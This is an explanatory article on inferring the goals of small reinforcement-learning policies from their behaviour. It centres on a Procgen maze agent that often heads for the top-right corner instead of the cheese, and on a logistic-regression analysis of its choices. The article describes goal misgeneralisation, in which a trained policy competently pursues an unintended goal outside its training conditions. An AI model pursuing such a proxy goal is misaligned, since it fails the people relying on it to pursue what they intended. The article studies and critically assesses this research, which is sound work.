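# Inferring what small reinforcement-learning policies pursue from their behaviour

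## What a behavioural explanation of a trained policy claims

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The result is a policy, a function that takes an observation and returns a probability for each action open to the agent. Today the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that nobody chose by hand. The designers know which reward they used, but they cannot tell from this alone what the trained policy responds to, or what it will do in a situation that never came up in training.

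Researchers can investigate what a policy pursues by studying the network's internal activity, or by changing its inputs and looking for patterns in its recorded actions. An explanation based only on a policy's inputs and actions is called a black-box explanation. Small policies are useful subjects because researchers can generate thousands of environments for them and edit those environments at will. For example, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 small maze agents and ran each one through 276 kinds of test environment, with a hundred episodes of each kind.

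### The maze agent

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) trained a family of policies on a maze game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with randomly generated levels. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the maze and has to find a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) later studied one of these policies at length.

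That network has 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than a language model but still far too many to read. At every step it receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour picture of the whole maze and returns probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory, so the same picture always produces the same probabilities. The only reward is +10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step. Cheese fifty steps away is therefore worth about 9.5 at the start, so discounting mildly favours short routes.

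Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, each with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. On these levels, a policy that heads for the top-right region and then picks up the cheese does about as well as one that heads for the cheese from the start.

To see which of the two they had, Mini and colleagues generated new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded rollouts (single episodes of a policy acting in one environment). In many mazes the mouse went to the cheese. In others, with the same network and the same weights, it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, where there was nothing to collect. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier post about the project, includes a maze in which the mouse comes within three squares of the cheese and then leaves for the corner.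 In some mazes it reaches neither. The policy could still navigate corridors in the new mazes, but it no longer reliably went to the cheese.

This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend when it is outside its training conditions. A mouse stuck against a wall would also miss the cheese, but that would be a failure of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the problem can arise even when the specification is correct. The maze reward was correct throughout, since it was given only for reaching the cheese.

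Training may contain nothing that separates the intended goal from a stand-in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a clean example, in mazes where the cheese and a dish share a square. Any shortest path to the dish is then a shortest path to the cheese, so the reward does not favour a cheese-seeking policy over a dish-seeking one. Which policy emerges depends on which is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Brown and Young keep the 2022 definition but ask more broadly how an agent's training history shapes what it pursues in new environments, whether or not anyone intended it.

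Langosco and colleagues also gave the idea a formal definition. Take a recorded rollout τ and compare two explanations of it. On the first, the rollout came from an "agent" pursuing some reward function R. Its probability is an average over all the candidate rewards, each weighted by its prior plausibility η(R):

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

Under the other explanation, the behaviour came from a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to observations with no objective behind it, and a similar average over devices gives p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low while p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. The team checked this on artificial rollouts in a 20 × 20 grid. For rollouts that went straight to the goal's old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means a better fit).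 For rollouts that mostly wandered at random, it was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, so the device explanation fit slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and for the maze networks the researchers relied on the looser verbal definition.

Only some mazes give evidence of whether a policy is steering the mouse towards the cheese or towards the top-right corner. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner begin together and usually split at a square called the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and a mouse heading for either place would take the same steps. In mazes with a decision square, the mouse's choice there is close to a yes-or-no outcome, which researchers can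 record thousands of times and try to explain.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose the recordings show that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the cheese is near the decision square. A natural summary is "nearness matters", which could mean any of four things, ordered here from the weakest claim to the strongest.

It could be a *predictive* claim that someone who knows the distance can forecast the mouse's choice better than someone who does not. Recorded rollouts are enough to establish this if the forecast also works on mazes that were not used to produce it.

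The explanation could be a *causal* claim that the mouse's choices would change if a researcher changed the distance between the cheese and the decision square and left everything else alone. Recordings alone do not show this, and the experiment is awkward to arrange. Moving the cheese two squares to the left also changes its distance from the corner, and perhaps the number of turns on the way.

A *goal* claim, such as that the policy pursues the cheese, goes further. Anyone who makes it is predicting a whole pattern of behaviour, including in mazes nobody has tried. If someone moves the cheese or redraws the walls, the mouse should find the new route. But several goals can fit the same rollouts. Langosco and colleagues found this in another game, CoinRun, where an agent trained with a coin at the right-hand end of each level kept running to the right when they moved the coin. Both "go right"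 and "go to the tall wall at the end" fitted that behaviour. The second no longer fitted when they made the wall permeable, because the agent ran through it every time it got there.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take this difficulty much further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also using the example of a mouse and cheese. They start from MacDermott and colleagues' definition, which says that behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis of optimising some utility predicts it well. They ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would pursue a replacement, or the same cheese in a different grid. In a grid with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a measure of how well a formal model fits the system.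 That seems right about goals in general, but it may be less of a problem in a maze. A researcher who decides in advance which mazes count and which rival destinations to compare can still find that one hypothesis predicts the mouse's behaviour and another does not.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) summarises work showing that behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal outright if the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer has full information and can design the environments. A policy that goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next is unlikely to satisfy the assumption of perfect generalisation, at least if its goal has to be either the cheese or the corner.

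The last kind of claim is the *mechanism* claim, which says that a particular part of the network produces the behaviour. Mini and colleagues made such a claim about eleven of the network's internal channels, and they had to read and alter the network's activations to support it. A black-box explanation cannot support a mechanism claim on its own, because two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently.

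The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but a stronger claim can be true when a weaker one is false. A real influence can fail to show up in recordings if a second influence cancels it, and a network channel can encode the cheese's position even if the policy has no tendency to go there. Evidence for a weaker claim never establishes a stronger one by itself, though everyday language makes it easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

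"The mouse is attending to the cheese" can be read as several different claims, which are easy to confuse. It might mean only that the cheese's position helps to predict the mouse's path, or that moving the cheese would change the path, or that the mouse is trying to reach the cheese, or that something in the network encodes where the cheese is. Some of these can be true when others are false. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so a policy could in principle use it as a landmark for finding the corner. Such a policy would respond to the cheese without pursuing it. Turner and colleagues raise this possibility in their post, though they thought their experiments on the network's internals were evidence against it.

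The same ambiguity came up in the comments on the post, where a reader asked why it treated one cheese-tracking channel as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation" when the channel might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. One author replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target that tracks the cheese, so changing the apparent location of the cheese counts as changing the motivation. Under that definition, the reader's two descriptions hardly conflict. Moving the cheese and watching the mouse would not have shown which description was right, because both predict that the mouse will follow the cheese.

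### Observation and intervention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes a standard illustration of the difference between the predictive claim and the causal one from Jeffrey (1969). When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The falling mercury is an excellent predictor of the storm, but lowering the mercury by hand while the pressure is steady does not cause a storm. Pressure is a confounder because it influences both the barometer reading and the weather, so they vary together although neither causes the other.

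The probability of a storm on days when the barometer happens to read low, P(storm | reading = low), is different from the probability of a storm when someone sets the reading low, P(storm | do(reading = low)). Watching barometers for a century gives a very good estimate of the first. Estimating the second requires an intervention or an assumption about what causes what.

Maze features are correlated in much the same way. The position of the cheese determines both its path distance from the decision square (the number of legal steps) and its straight-line distance (ignoring walls), and in randomly generated mazes the two tend to increase together. A policy that responded only to path distance would therefore still make choices that correlate with straight-line distance. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of problem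 in practice with two agents that looked alike while the researchers only watched them collect a reward, but behaved quite differently once the researchers moved it.

### Logistic regression

Recordings are easy to collect, though, and the usual first step is to test how well they predict the outcome. Whether the mouse reaches the cheese is a yes-or-no outcome, and the standard tool for predicting one is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a "yes" from a list of measured features. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the method for sorting documents, and the same steps apply to mazes.

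Write 1 for a rollout that reaches the cheese and 0 for one that does not. Each maze supplies some features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the path distance from the decision square to the cheese. The method multiplies each feature by a weight, or coefficient, then adds up the results together with a constant b, the intercept:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The total z can be any number, positive or negative, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function converts one into the other:

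p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0, the probability p is one half. It approaches 1 as z becomes large and positive, and 0 as z becomes large and negative. Solving for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)). The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds (four to one when p is 0.8), so z is the logarithm of the odds. The model's one substantive assumption is that these log-odds are a weighted sum of the features.

In an invented example, the only feature is the path distance to the cheese, the intercept is 2 and the coefficient is −0.2. At five steps, z is 1 and the predicted chance of reaching the cheese is 73%. At ten steps it is 50%, and at fifteen, 27%. Each extra step subtracts 0.2 from the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 0.82. The effect on the probability varies because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

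With several features, each coefficient gives the change in log-odds for a one-unit increase in its feature while the others stay fixed. Its sign shows the direction of the change. Its size depends on the feature's units, so analysts often rescale every feature before comparing coefficients, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the method can test whether a feature is associated with an outcome over and above the other features. This is still a predictive claim, because only the features included in the model are held fixed and an unmeasured confounder still distorts the coefficients.

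Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Left to itself, this procedure will also fit accidents of the particular mazes in the sample, a fault known as overfitting. L1 regularisation counters it with a charge on the size of the weights. The fit now maximises

Σ log P(outcome | features) − α Σ |wᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the mazes and α sets how heavy the charge is. A feature has to improve the predictions by enough to pay for its weight. Many do not, and the method sets their weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of features to interpret. A zero does not prove that the feature is irrelevant, however. When two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty may keep one and drop the other.

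Analysts test the result by measuring held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on mazes they set aside before fitting. A single batch may be unrepresentative, so they commonly repeat the process with different batches set aside and average the scores.

Even a correctly measured accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a company looking for the 100 tweets about its pies in a set of a million. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but finds none of them. For a maze policy, the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. In the mazes that Mini and colleagues analysed, always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, and their regression on three distances is right 82.4% of the time, so the distances add eleven percentage points.

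## Predicting one maze policy's choices by logistic regression

The three distances in that regression came from hunches the researchers formed while watching videos of the mouse in mazes with the cheese in unfamiliar places and trying to guess which way it would turn at the decision square. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) describe how they turned these hunches into measurements and tested them in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*. Mini and colleagues report the same analysis and explain more fully which mazes it included.

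### From hunches to features

From the videos, Grietzer and Turner had the impression that the mouse was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was close to it, and when either the mouse or the cheese was close to the top-right corner. The effect of closeness seemed to them gradual, and both the number of legal steps and the straight-line distance through the walls seemed to matter.

They did not treat these impressions as observations, because the videos are hard to interpret by eye and because shard theory had shaped what they were looking for. Shard theory is the hypothesis that training gives an agent several separate tendencies, each of which is stronger in situations like those where it earned reward. In training, whenever the mouse made a move clearly towards the cheese, the cheese was almost always near both the mouse and the corner. If the theory is right, cheese far from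 either should attract the mouse less.

One of the hunches was that the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the policy's choices separately from the number of steps to it. A policy that maximised its discounted reward would not show this effect, because the reward is discounted by the number of steps, whatever the straight-line distance. Nearby cheese is also no easier to see, since the network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. According to the project's first post, by Mini and colleagues, Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began. This makes a positive result somewhat more credible than if the team had come across it among many features.

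The team drew 10,000 different maze seeds at random from the numbers between zero and a million. The game uses a seed to generate a maze, including its walls and the position of the cheese. The team ran the policy once in each maze and recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese.

They then discarded every maze without a decision square, since reaching the cheese there is no evidence of which place the mouse was heading for. Keeping these mazes would also have inflated the results, because a regression could score well just by identifying the mazes where the mouse has no choice.

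Mini and colleagues also dropped the mazes with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The policy had trained on cheese in that region, so these mazes are a poor test of how it generalises. The cheese in them is also probably only a few steps from the decision square. After both exclusions, 5,239 rollouts remained. The results therefore describe about half of the mazes the generator produces, those in which the mouse faces a real choice in an unfamiliar situation.

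The next step was to express the hunches as numbers, and most of them allowed several versions. "The top-right" could mean the single top-right square of the maze or the whole 5 × 5 region where cheese used to appear. For the mouse's position the team used the decision square, since that is where the paths part. They ended up with five pairs of landmarks:

- the cheese and the top-right square
- the cheese and the top-right 5 × 5 region
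- the cheese and the decision square
- the decision square and the top-right square
- the decision square and the top-right 5 × 5 region

Measuring each pair by straight-line distance and by path distance gives ten features. The eleventh is the norm of the cheese's coordinates, √(x² + y²), where x and y count squares from the bottom-left corner of the full 25 × 25 grid. Many mazes are smaller than the grid and have padding around them, so the position of their top-right square varies and the network has to compute it from the image. The norm can be calculated without locating that square. Grietzer and Turner included it as the simplest way a network might register that the cheese is towards the top right.

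### What each feature predicts alone

The team first fitted a separate logistic regression for each feature, with L1 regularisation. They trained each one on a random 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged its accuracy over 1,000 such splits. The baseline accuracy was 71.4%.

| Landmarks | Accuracy with straight-line distance | Accuracy with path distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right 5 × 5 region | 77.5% | 73.5% |
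| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5 × 5 region | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The norm of the cheese's coordinates scored 71.3%, so six of the eleven features beat the baseline. All six are distances from the cheese to something else, and all had negative coefficients. The greater these distances were, the less often the mouse reached the cheese, as the researchers had expected.

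The smallest differences in the table mean little. With 5,239 mazes, the standard error of an accuracy near 77% is about 0.6 percentage points, so these figures cannot show whether the mouse's choice has more to do with the top-right square or with the region around it. Straight-line distance has a clearer advantage over path distance, about four points, for the two pairs that join the cheese to the top right. Neither distance affects the reward, because the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. This already suggests that the policy is doing something other than working out which route earns the most reward.

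A regression on a nearly useless feature can be slightly less accurate than a constant guess. Chance patterns in the mazes it was fitted on will sometimes lead it to predict "no cheese", and its accuracy falls below the baseline if those predictions are wrong more often than right in the test mazes.

A feature can influence the mouse's choice even if its accuracy score is near the baseline. Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is a yes or a no, and the cutoff is usually a probability of one half. Suppose that moving the decision square away from the corner lowered the mouse's chance of reaching the cheese from 90% to 60%. The effect would be large, but the regression would still predict "cheese" in every maze, so its accuracy would equal the baseline. A feature that predicts little alone can also improve a model that includes other features. In the first post, Mini and colleagues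 found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region improved a model that already contained three other distances, although the same feature scored only 70.8% by itself in the later analysis.

### Three distances together

Several of the six successful features measure nearly the same thing. The team kept the three whose coefficients held the same sign most reliably when they refitted the regression on different mazes and different sets of features. With these three features, the model calculates

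z = 1.355 − 1.405 a − 0.577 b − 0.516 c

where a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, b is the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and c is the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. The sigmoid function then turns z into the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese.

This model correctly predicted the policy's choice in 82.4% of held-out mazes, averaged over ten random splits, about five points better than the best single feature. Always guessing "cheese" is wrong in 28.6% of mazes and the model is wrong in 17.6%, so it makes about 38% fewer errors than this baseline. Over all 5,239 mazes, that would be roughly 920 wrong predictions instead of 1,500.

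In the first post, Mini and colleagues reported a model with four features, which they fitted on 8,000 mazes and tested on 2,000 others. It was right 83.3% of the time, against a baseline of 69.1% in the test mazes, so it removed about 46% of the baseline's errors. The fourth feature was the distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region. Its coefficient was positive, the opposite of what the team expected, and they later dropped the feature as a probable statistical artefact. The two versions used different batches of mazes with different baselines, so the difference between 83.3% and 82.4% doesn't measure how much the fourth feature contributed.

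The way the team chose those four features may also have made the result look slightly better than it was. Grietzer began with all the candidates, removed them one at a time, and kept the ones whose removal lowered the accuracy on the test mazes. A feature that happened to suit those mazes was more likely to be kept, so the test was no longer fully independent of the model. For the later analysis, Grietzer and Turner ran the policy in a second batch of 10,000 mazes and found the same ranking of features by predictive strength, so the main pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

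### A worked example

To use the formula, one has to know the units of a, b and c. The paper does not report whether the distances were rescaled before fitting, but the coefficients make no sense for distances counted in squares. Every maze in the analysis has its cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region, so the cheese is at least five squares from the top-right square. A distance of five squares would contribute −7.0 to z. Even if the other two distances were zero, the predicted chance of reaching the cheese would be about 0.3%, but the mouse reached it in 71.4% of these mazes.

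The coefficients make sense if the team standardised the features, so that each one is measured in standard deviations from its mean. A fitted logistic regression's average prediction should be close to the actual share of successes. If the features are standardised and roughly bell-shaped, the average prediction is about 71%, very close to the actual share. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the features were standardised, and the numbers that follow depend on that assumption.

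In a maze that is average in all three respects, a, b and c are zero. Then z is 1.355, and the chance of reaching the cheese is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.355)), or 79.5%. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner and nothing else changes, z falls by 1.405 to −0.05 and the chance drops to about 49%, so the model narrowly predicts that the mouse misses the cheese.

| Maze | z | Predicted chance of cheese |
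|---|---|---|
| Cheese one standard deviation nearer the corner | 2.760 | 94% |
| Average on all three distances | 1.355 | 79.5% |
| Path from decision square to cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.778 | 69% |
| Both distances from decision square to cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.262 | 57% |
| Cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner | −0.050 | 49% |
| All three distances one standard deviation longer | −1.143 | 24% |

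The prediction for an average maze, 79.5%, is higher than the average over all mazes, 71.4%, because the sigmoid flattens out near the top. Unusually close cheese can raise the prediction by at most about twenty points, but unusually distant cheese can lower it by far more.

In this model, the distance from the cheese to the corner has by far the largest effect. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour on its way to the corner to pick up the cheese. In the other, the cheese is only two squares off the route but farther from the corner, and the mouse walks past it. Two mazes are weak evidence, but a policy that considered only the length of the detour would be more likely to do the reverse.

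The percentages in the table show how the model makes its predictions, but they are a poor guide to how strongly the policy responds to each distance. Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of such coefficients are often unreliable, and they base their argument on the signs and how stable these are. The fourth row is more realistic than the third, because in these mazes the cheese is rarely both far from the decision square by path and close to it in a straight line.

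### What the authors concluded

Mini and colleagues concluded from the regression that the policy pursues "context-dependent" goals. They had asked whether the network chooses between the cheese and the corner at random or according to the maze. If it chose at random with the same odds everywhere, measurements of the maze would not help predict its choice. Three distances help a good deal, so features of the maze, or something that varies with them, must affect where the mouse goes.

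The result shows that the policy does not choose between the cheese and the corner at random, but it is less clear that the policy has "goals". A fixed set of reactions to the picture, with no objective behind them, could be just as predictable. So could a single fixed trade-off between the value of the cheese and the effort of reaching it, which would also favour the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

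In their main text, Mini and colleagues also conclude that the pursuit of cheese is "perceptually activated" by visual proximity. In the model with all three distances, the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese keeps a negative coefficient. If two mazes have the same path distance, the model therefore predicts that the mouse will reach the cheese more often in the one where the cheese looks closer. Such activation would depart from reward maximisation, for which only the number of steps should matter.

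The same researchers are more cautious elsewhere. In an appendix to the paper, they express "strong confidence" only in the influence of path distance and say they suspect that straight-line distance also matters. Grietzer and Turner call the evidence for the straight-line effect weak and say that Turner would no longer make it a headline result of the first post. They are much surer of the other two distances, partly because they also edited mazes by hand and watched how the policy responded. The cautious reading is better because the two distances between the decision square and the cheese are so closely related that a regression can hardly separate them. In the second batch of mazes, the model also did equally well without the straight-line distance.

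Grietzer and Turner acknowledge that their procedure was not rigorous. A statistician they consulted told them that no rigorous method would suit their situation without much more work. They therefore put off drawing strong conclusions until they understood the network's internals better.

### What the accuracy figure leaves open

The regression is wrong in about one maze in six, which may be partly because the policy's behaviour is partly random. At each step the simulation samples an action from the network's probabilities, so the same mouse in the same maze can reach the cheese on one run and miss it on the next. If the mouse has a 70% chance of reaching the cheese in some maze, nobody can predict a single run there correctly more than 70% of the time, however well they understand the policy.

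The team ran the policy only once in each maze, so their data cannot separate this randomness from gaps in the model. In mazes that are average on all three distances, the predicted chance that the mouse reaches the cheese is 79.5%. The mouse may reach it about four times in five in every one of these mazes, in which case the regression has left nothing out. Or it may always reach the cheese in four-fifths of them and never in the rest, because of some feature of the walls that nobody measured. The regression would be equally accurate either way. Running the policy fifty times in each of a few hundred mazes would distinguish the two cases.

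Randomness can also distort the apparent effect of path distance. Suppose the mouse has already chosen the branch with the cheese, and each step has a 2% chance of taking it permanently off course. It would complete a five-step path 90% of the time, but a twenty-step path only 67% of the time. A regression would show that success is less likely on longer paths, even though the mouse was equally inclined towards the cheese in both cases. The effect is probably smaller for the real mouse, which can turn round after a wrong step. Grietzer and Turner recognised the problem, and when they edited mazes by hand, they looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese instead of whether the mouse reached it.

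The same measurement would improve the regression. The network's action probabilities at the decision square are available without running an episode, and they show how strongly the policy favours each branch before any action is sampled. Grietzer and Turner thought the effect of straight-line distance might be clearer in such data, but collecting it would have taken substantial extra work. Mini and colleagues had already found sampled runs too noisy for studying individual mazes, and preferred to draw an arrow on every square showing the direction the policy favoured there.

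Some of the errors may arise because logistic regression assumes that each extra unit of distance changes the log-odds by the same amount. In a comment under the first post, a member of the team presented heatmaps of how often the mouse found the cheese at each position relative to the top-right corner, based on 10,000 mazes with decision squares. The mouse always found the cheese within the 5 × 5 region used in training. Outside that region, its success rate was clearly related to the cheese's position, but not linearly. A model that allowed for a curved relationship might predict better from the same three distances.

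The regression also can't distinguish rollouts that end at the corner from those that end at neither the cheese nor the corner, because the team recorded only whether the mouse reached the cheese. A distance that predicts "no cheese" may therefore predict that the mouse goes to the corner in some mazes and stops elsewhere in others.

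## How far the maze regression coefficients can be trusted

Soon after the first post on the maze project appeared, a reader named Dan Braun warned the team about interpreting the coefficients of correlated features, saying that even the signs might be misleading. He was commenting on the positive coefficient for the distance from the decision square to the top-right region, which had already puzzled the team. But his warning applies to the whole regression, because every feature is a distance or position in the same maze, and in a large maze most distances tend to be large. Grietzer and Turner took up the problem in their follow-up analysis.

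### Why correlated distances cause trouble

A coefficient is supposed to give the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed. Estimating it requires mazes that differ in that feature but are alike in the rest. The path distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so few mazes have one long and the other short. This correlation between features, called multicollinearity, makes both estimates depend heavily on those few mazes, and a slightly different sample can shift weight from one coefficient to the other.

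The usual measure of it is the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of a feature's variance that a linear regression on the other features accounts for. The factor is roughly how many times larger this correlation makes the variance of the feature's estimated coefficient. It is 1 for a feature unrelated to the others.

When the model includes only the two cheese distances, R² is 0.886 squared, or 0.785, and the variance inflation factor is 1 / 0.215, about 4.65. Grietzer and Turner report 4.64 and 4.66 for these two features in the three-feature model, and 1.05 for the distance from the cheese to the corner. They treat anything above 4 as a warning sign. The standard error grows with the square root of the factor, so for these two coefficients it is a little more than double what it would be if the distances were uncorrelated. The 5,239 mazes therefore give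 about the same precision for these coefficients as 1,130 mazes with uncorrelated distances would.

Collinearity is far worse when the regression includes all six of the individually successful features. Mini and colleagues report variance inflation factors of 107.96 and 107.52 for the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the 5 × 5 region around it, which are almost the same measurement. The other five features account for 99% of the variance in each distance, which makes the standard error of its coefficient about ten times larger. The remaining four factors lie between 5 and just over 8.

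### The authors' tests

A statistician the team consulted suggested adding and removing features while watching for changes in accuracy and for sign flips, where a coefficient changes sign when the features or data change. Grietzer and Turner began with all six features and got an average accuracy of 84.1% over 2,000 random splits into training and test mazes. Each feature had a negative coefficient when it was the only one in the model.

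| Distance | Coefficient with all six features | Coefficient with three features |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to top-right square, path | +1.142 | not included |
| Cheese to 5 × 5 region, straight line | +0.282 | not included |
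| Cheese to 5 × 5 region, path | −0.003 | not included |

Three features stayed clearly negative, two flipped and one fell almost to zero. The team kept the first three.

The paper prints the third coefficient as +0.523, almost certainly missing a minus sign. The other figures in that regression are identical to those in the post, the paper lists this feature among the three whose signs never flipped, and Grietzer and Turner found −0.515 and −0.419 in related regressions. The error matters because a positive value would mean that the feature behind the claim about visual proximity had failed the team's own test.

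The team also fitted the regression on 200 random subsets of the features. According to Grietzer and Turner, the coefficients for the two distances between the decision square and the cheese never changed sign, while the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner did so a few times and those for the other features much more often. Mini and colleagues report that none of the three ever changed sign. The two accounts may describe different tests. Mini and colleagues say the subsets came from six features, which have only 63 possible subsets, so 200 random draws must include many repeats. Grietzer and Turner do not say which features they drew from. A few sign changes for the distance to the corner would not be very surprising in either case, since some subsets also contain the distance to the 5 × 5 region, which is nearly the same feature.

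Finally, they removed features from the three-feature model:

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, path | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner only | 77.3% |

Removing either the straight-line distance or the path distance between the decision square and the cheese lowers the regression's score by less than a point, but removing both lowers it by five, so each can largely replace the other. The regression is therefore good evidence that the cheese's nearness to the decision square helps predict the outcome, but poor evidence about which distance is responsible. If anything, straight-line distance seems slightly more useful here than path distance. The team's greater confidence in path distance comes from edited mazes, not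 from this table.

### The coefficient with the unexpected sign

In the first post, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region had a coefficient of +1.326, so the regression predicted that the mouse would take the cheese more often when the decision square was farther from the corner. The team had expected the opposite, because the mouse earned its reward near the corner in training. When they used this feature alone, its coefficient was negative.

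Grietzer and Turner found that almost any fourth feature improved the three-feature model, often with its sign reversed, and that the improvements did not add up when they combined several such features. Adding the path distance from the cheese to the corner raised the accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, with a coefficient of +1.099. When they also added the distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region, the accuracy rose only to 84.5%. The new feature had a coefficient of +1.239, and the coefficient for the path distance fell to +0.038. They could think of no intuitive mechanism for these effects and concluded that the positive coefficient was an artefact.

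A later commenter on the first post suggested a mechanism. If a longer walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, a longer walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner, and so more likely to take the cheese.

The geometry of the mazes supports the commenter. They have no loops, so the route from the cheese to the corner has to pass through the decision square:

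path(cheese, corner) = path(cheese, decision square) + path(decision square, corner)

If the length of the path from the decision square to the cheese is fixed, a longer path from the cheese to the corner means a longer path from the decision square to the corner. The two features with puzzling signs therefore carry much the same information, which would explain why one made the other redundant. The identity also explains why the coefficient for the path from the decision square to the cheese went from −0.577 to −1.211 when the team added the path from the cheese to the corner. With the length of that added path fixed, a longer path from the decision square to the cheese also means a shorter one to the corner, and both changes make the policy less likely to go to the cheese.

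A coefficient can be genuine even if its sign reverses when another feature is added to the regression. Suppose that the log-odds of reaching the cheese are −2a + d, where a is the distance from the cheese to the corner and d is the distance from the decision square to the corner. Suppose that both are in standard deviations and that their correlation is 0.7. When d is one unit larger, a is 0.7 units larger on average, so the log-odds change by 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. A regression on d alone would give it a negative coefficient, although its own effect is positive. In this invented case, a regression on both features gets the sign right.

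Grietzer and Turner had themselves considered a simple policy that assigns a fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner and discounts each by the number of steps. If the odds of choosing the cheese depend on the ratio of the two discounted values, then

log-odds = constant − k × (steps to cheese) + k × (steps to corner)

for some positive k. This model predicts a positive coefficient of just the kind they set aside. It does not explain why the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner matters so much, so it cannot be the whole story. But the path from the cheese to the corner adds 1.7 points of accuracy to the three-feature model, more than twice what the model loses without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. On the regression evidence alone, the discarded influence has at least as good a claim to be real as the one the team kept.

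### Sampling error and the second batch

Stable signs across 2,000 splits add little evidence beyond the standard errors, because every split reuses the same 5,239 mazes and each training set contains 80% of them. Refitting on such overlapping samples moves a coefficient by only about half its standard error. A coefficient two standard errors from zero, on the border of conventional significance, would therefore change sign in about one split in 30,000. The test can still expose a very uncertain coefficient.

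Neither account gives standard errors for the coefficients. If the features were standardised, a rough calculation puts the standard error for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese near 0.1, even allowing for multicollinearity. The coefficient of −0.516 would then be about five standard errors from zero, so its sign would be unlikely to be due to chance. Braun's worry about unstable estimates is therefore probably not the most serious one in a sample this large. A precise coefficient can still be misleading if the model has the wrong form or omits an important variable.

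The regression omits an obvious variable, the size of the maze. Mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and large distances occur only in large mazes. If the policy behaves differently in large mazes for some other reason, such as the number of junctions, several distances could have stable negative coefficients even if none of them influences the mouse's choice.

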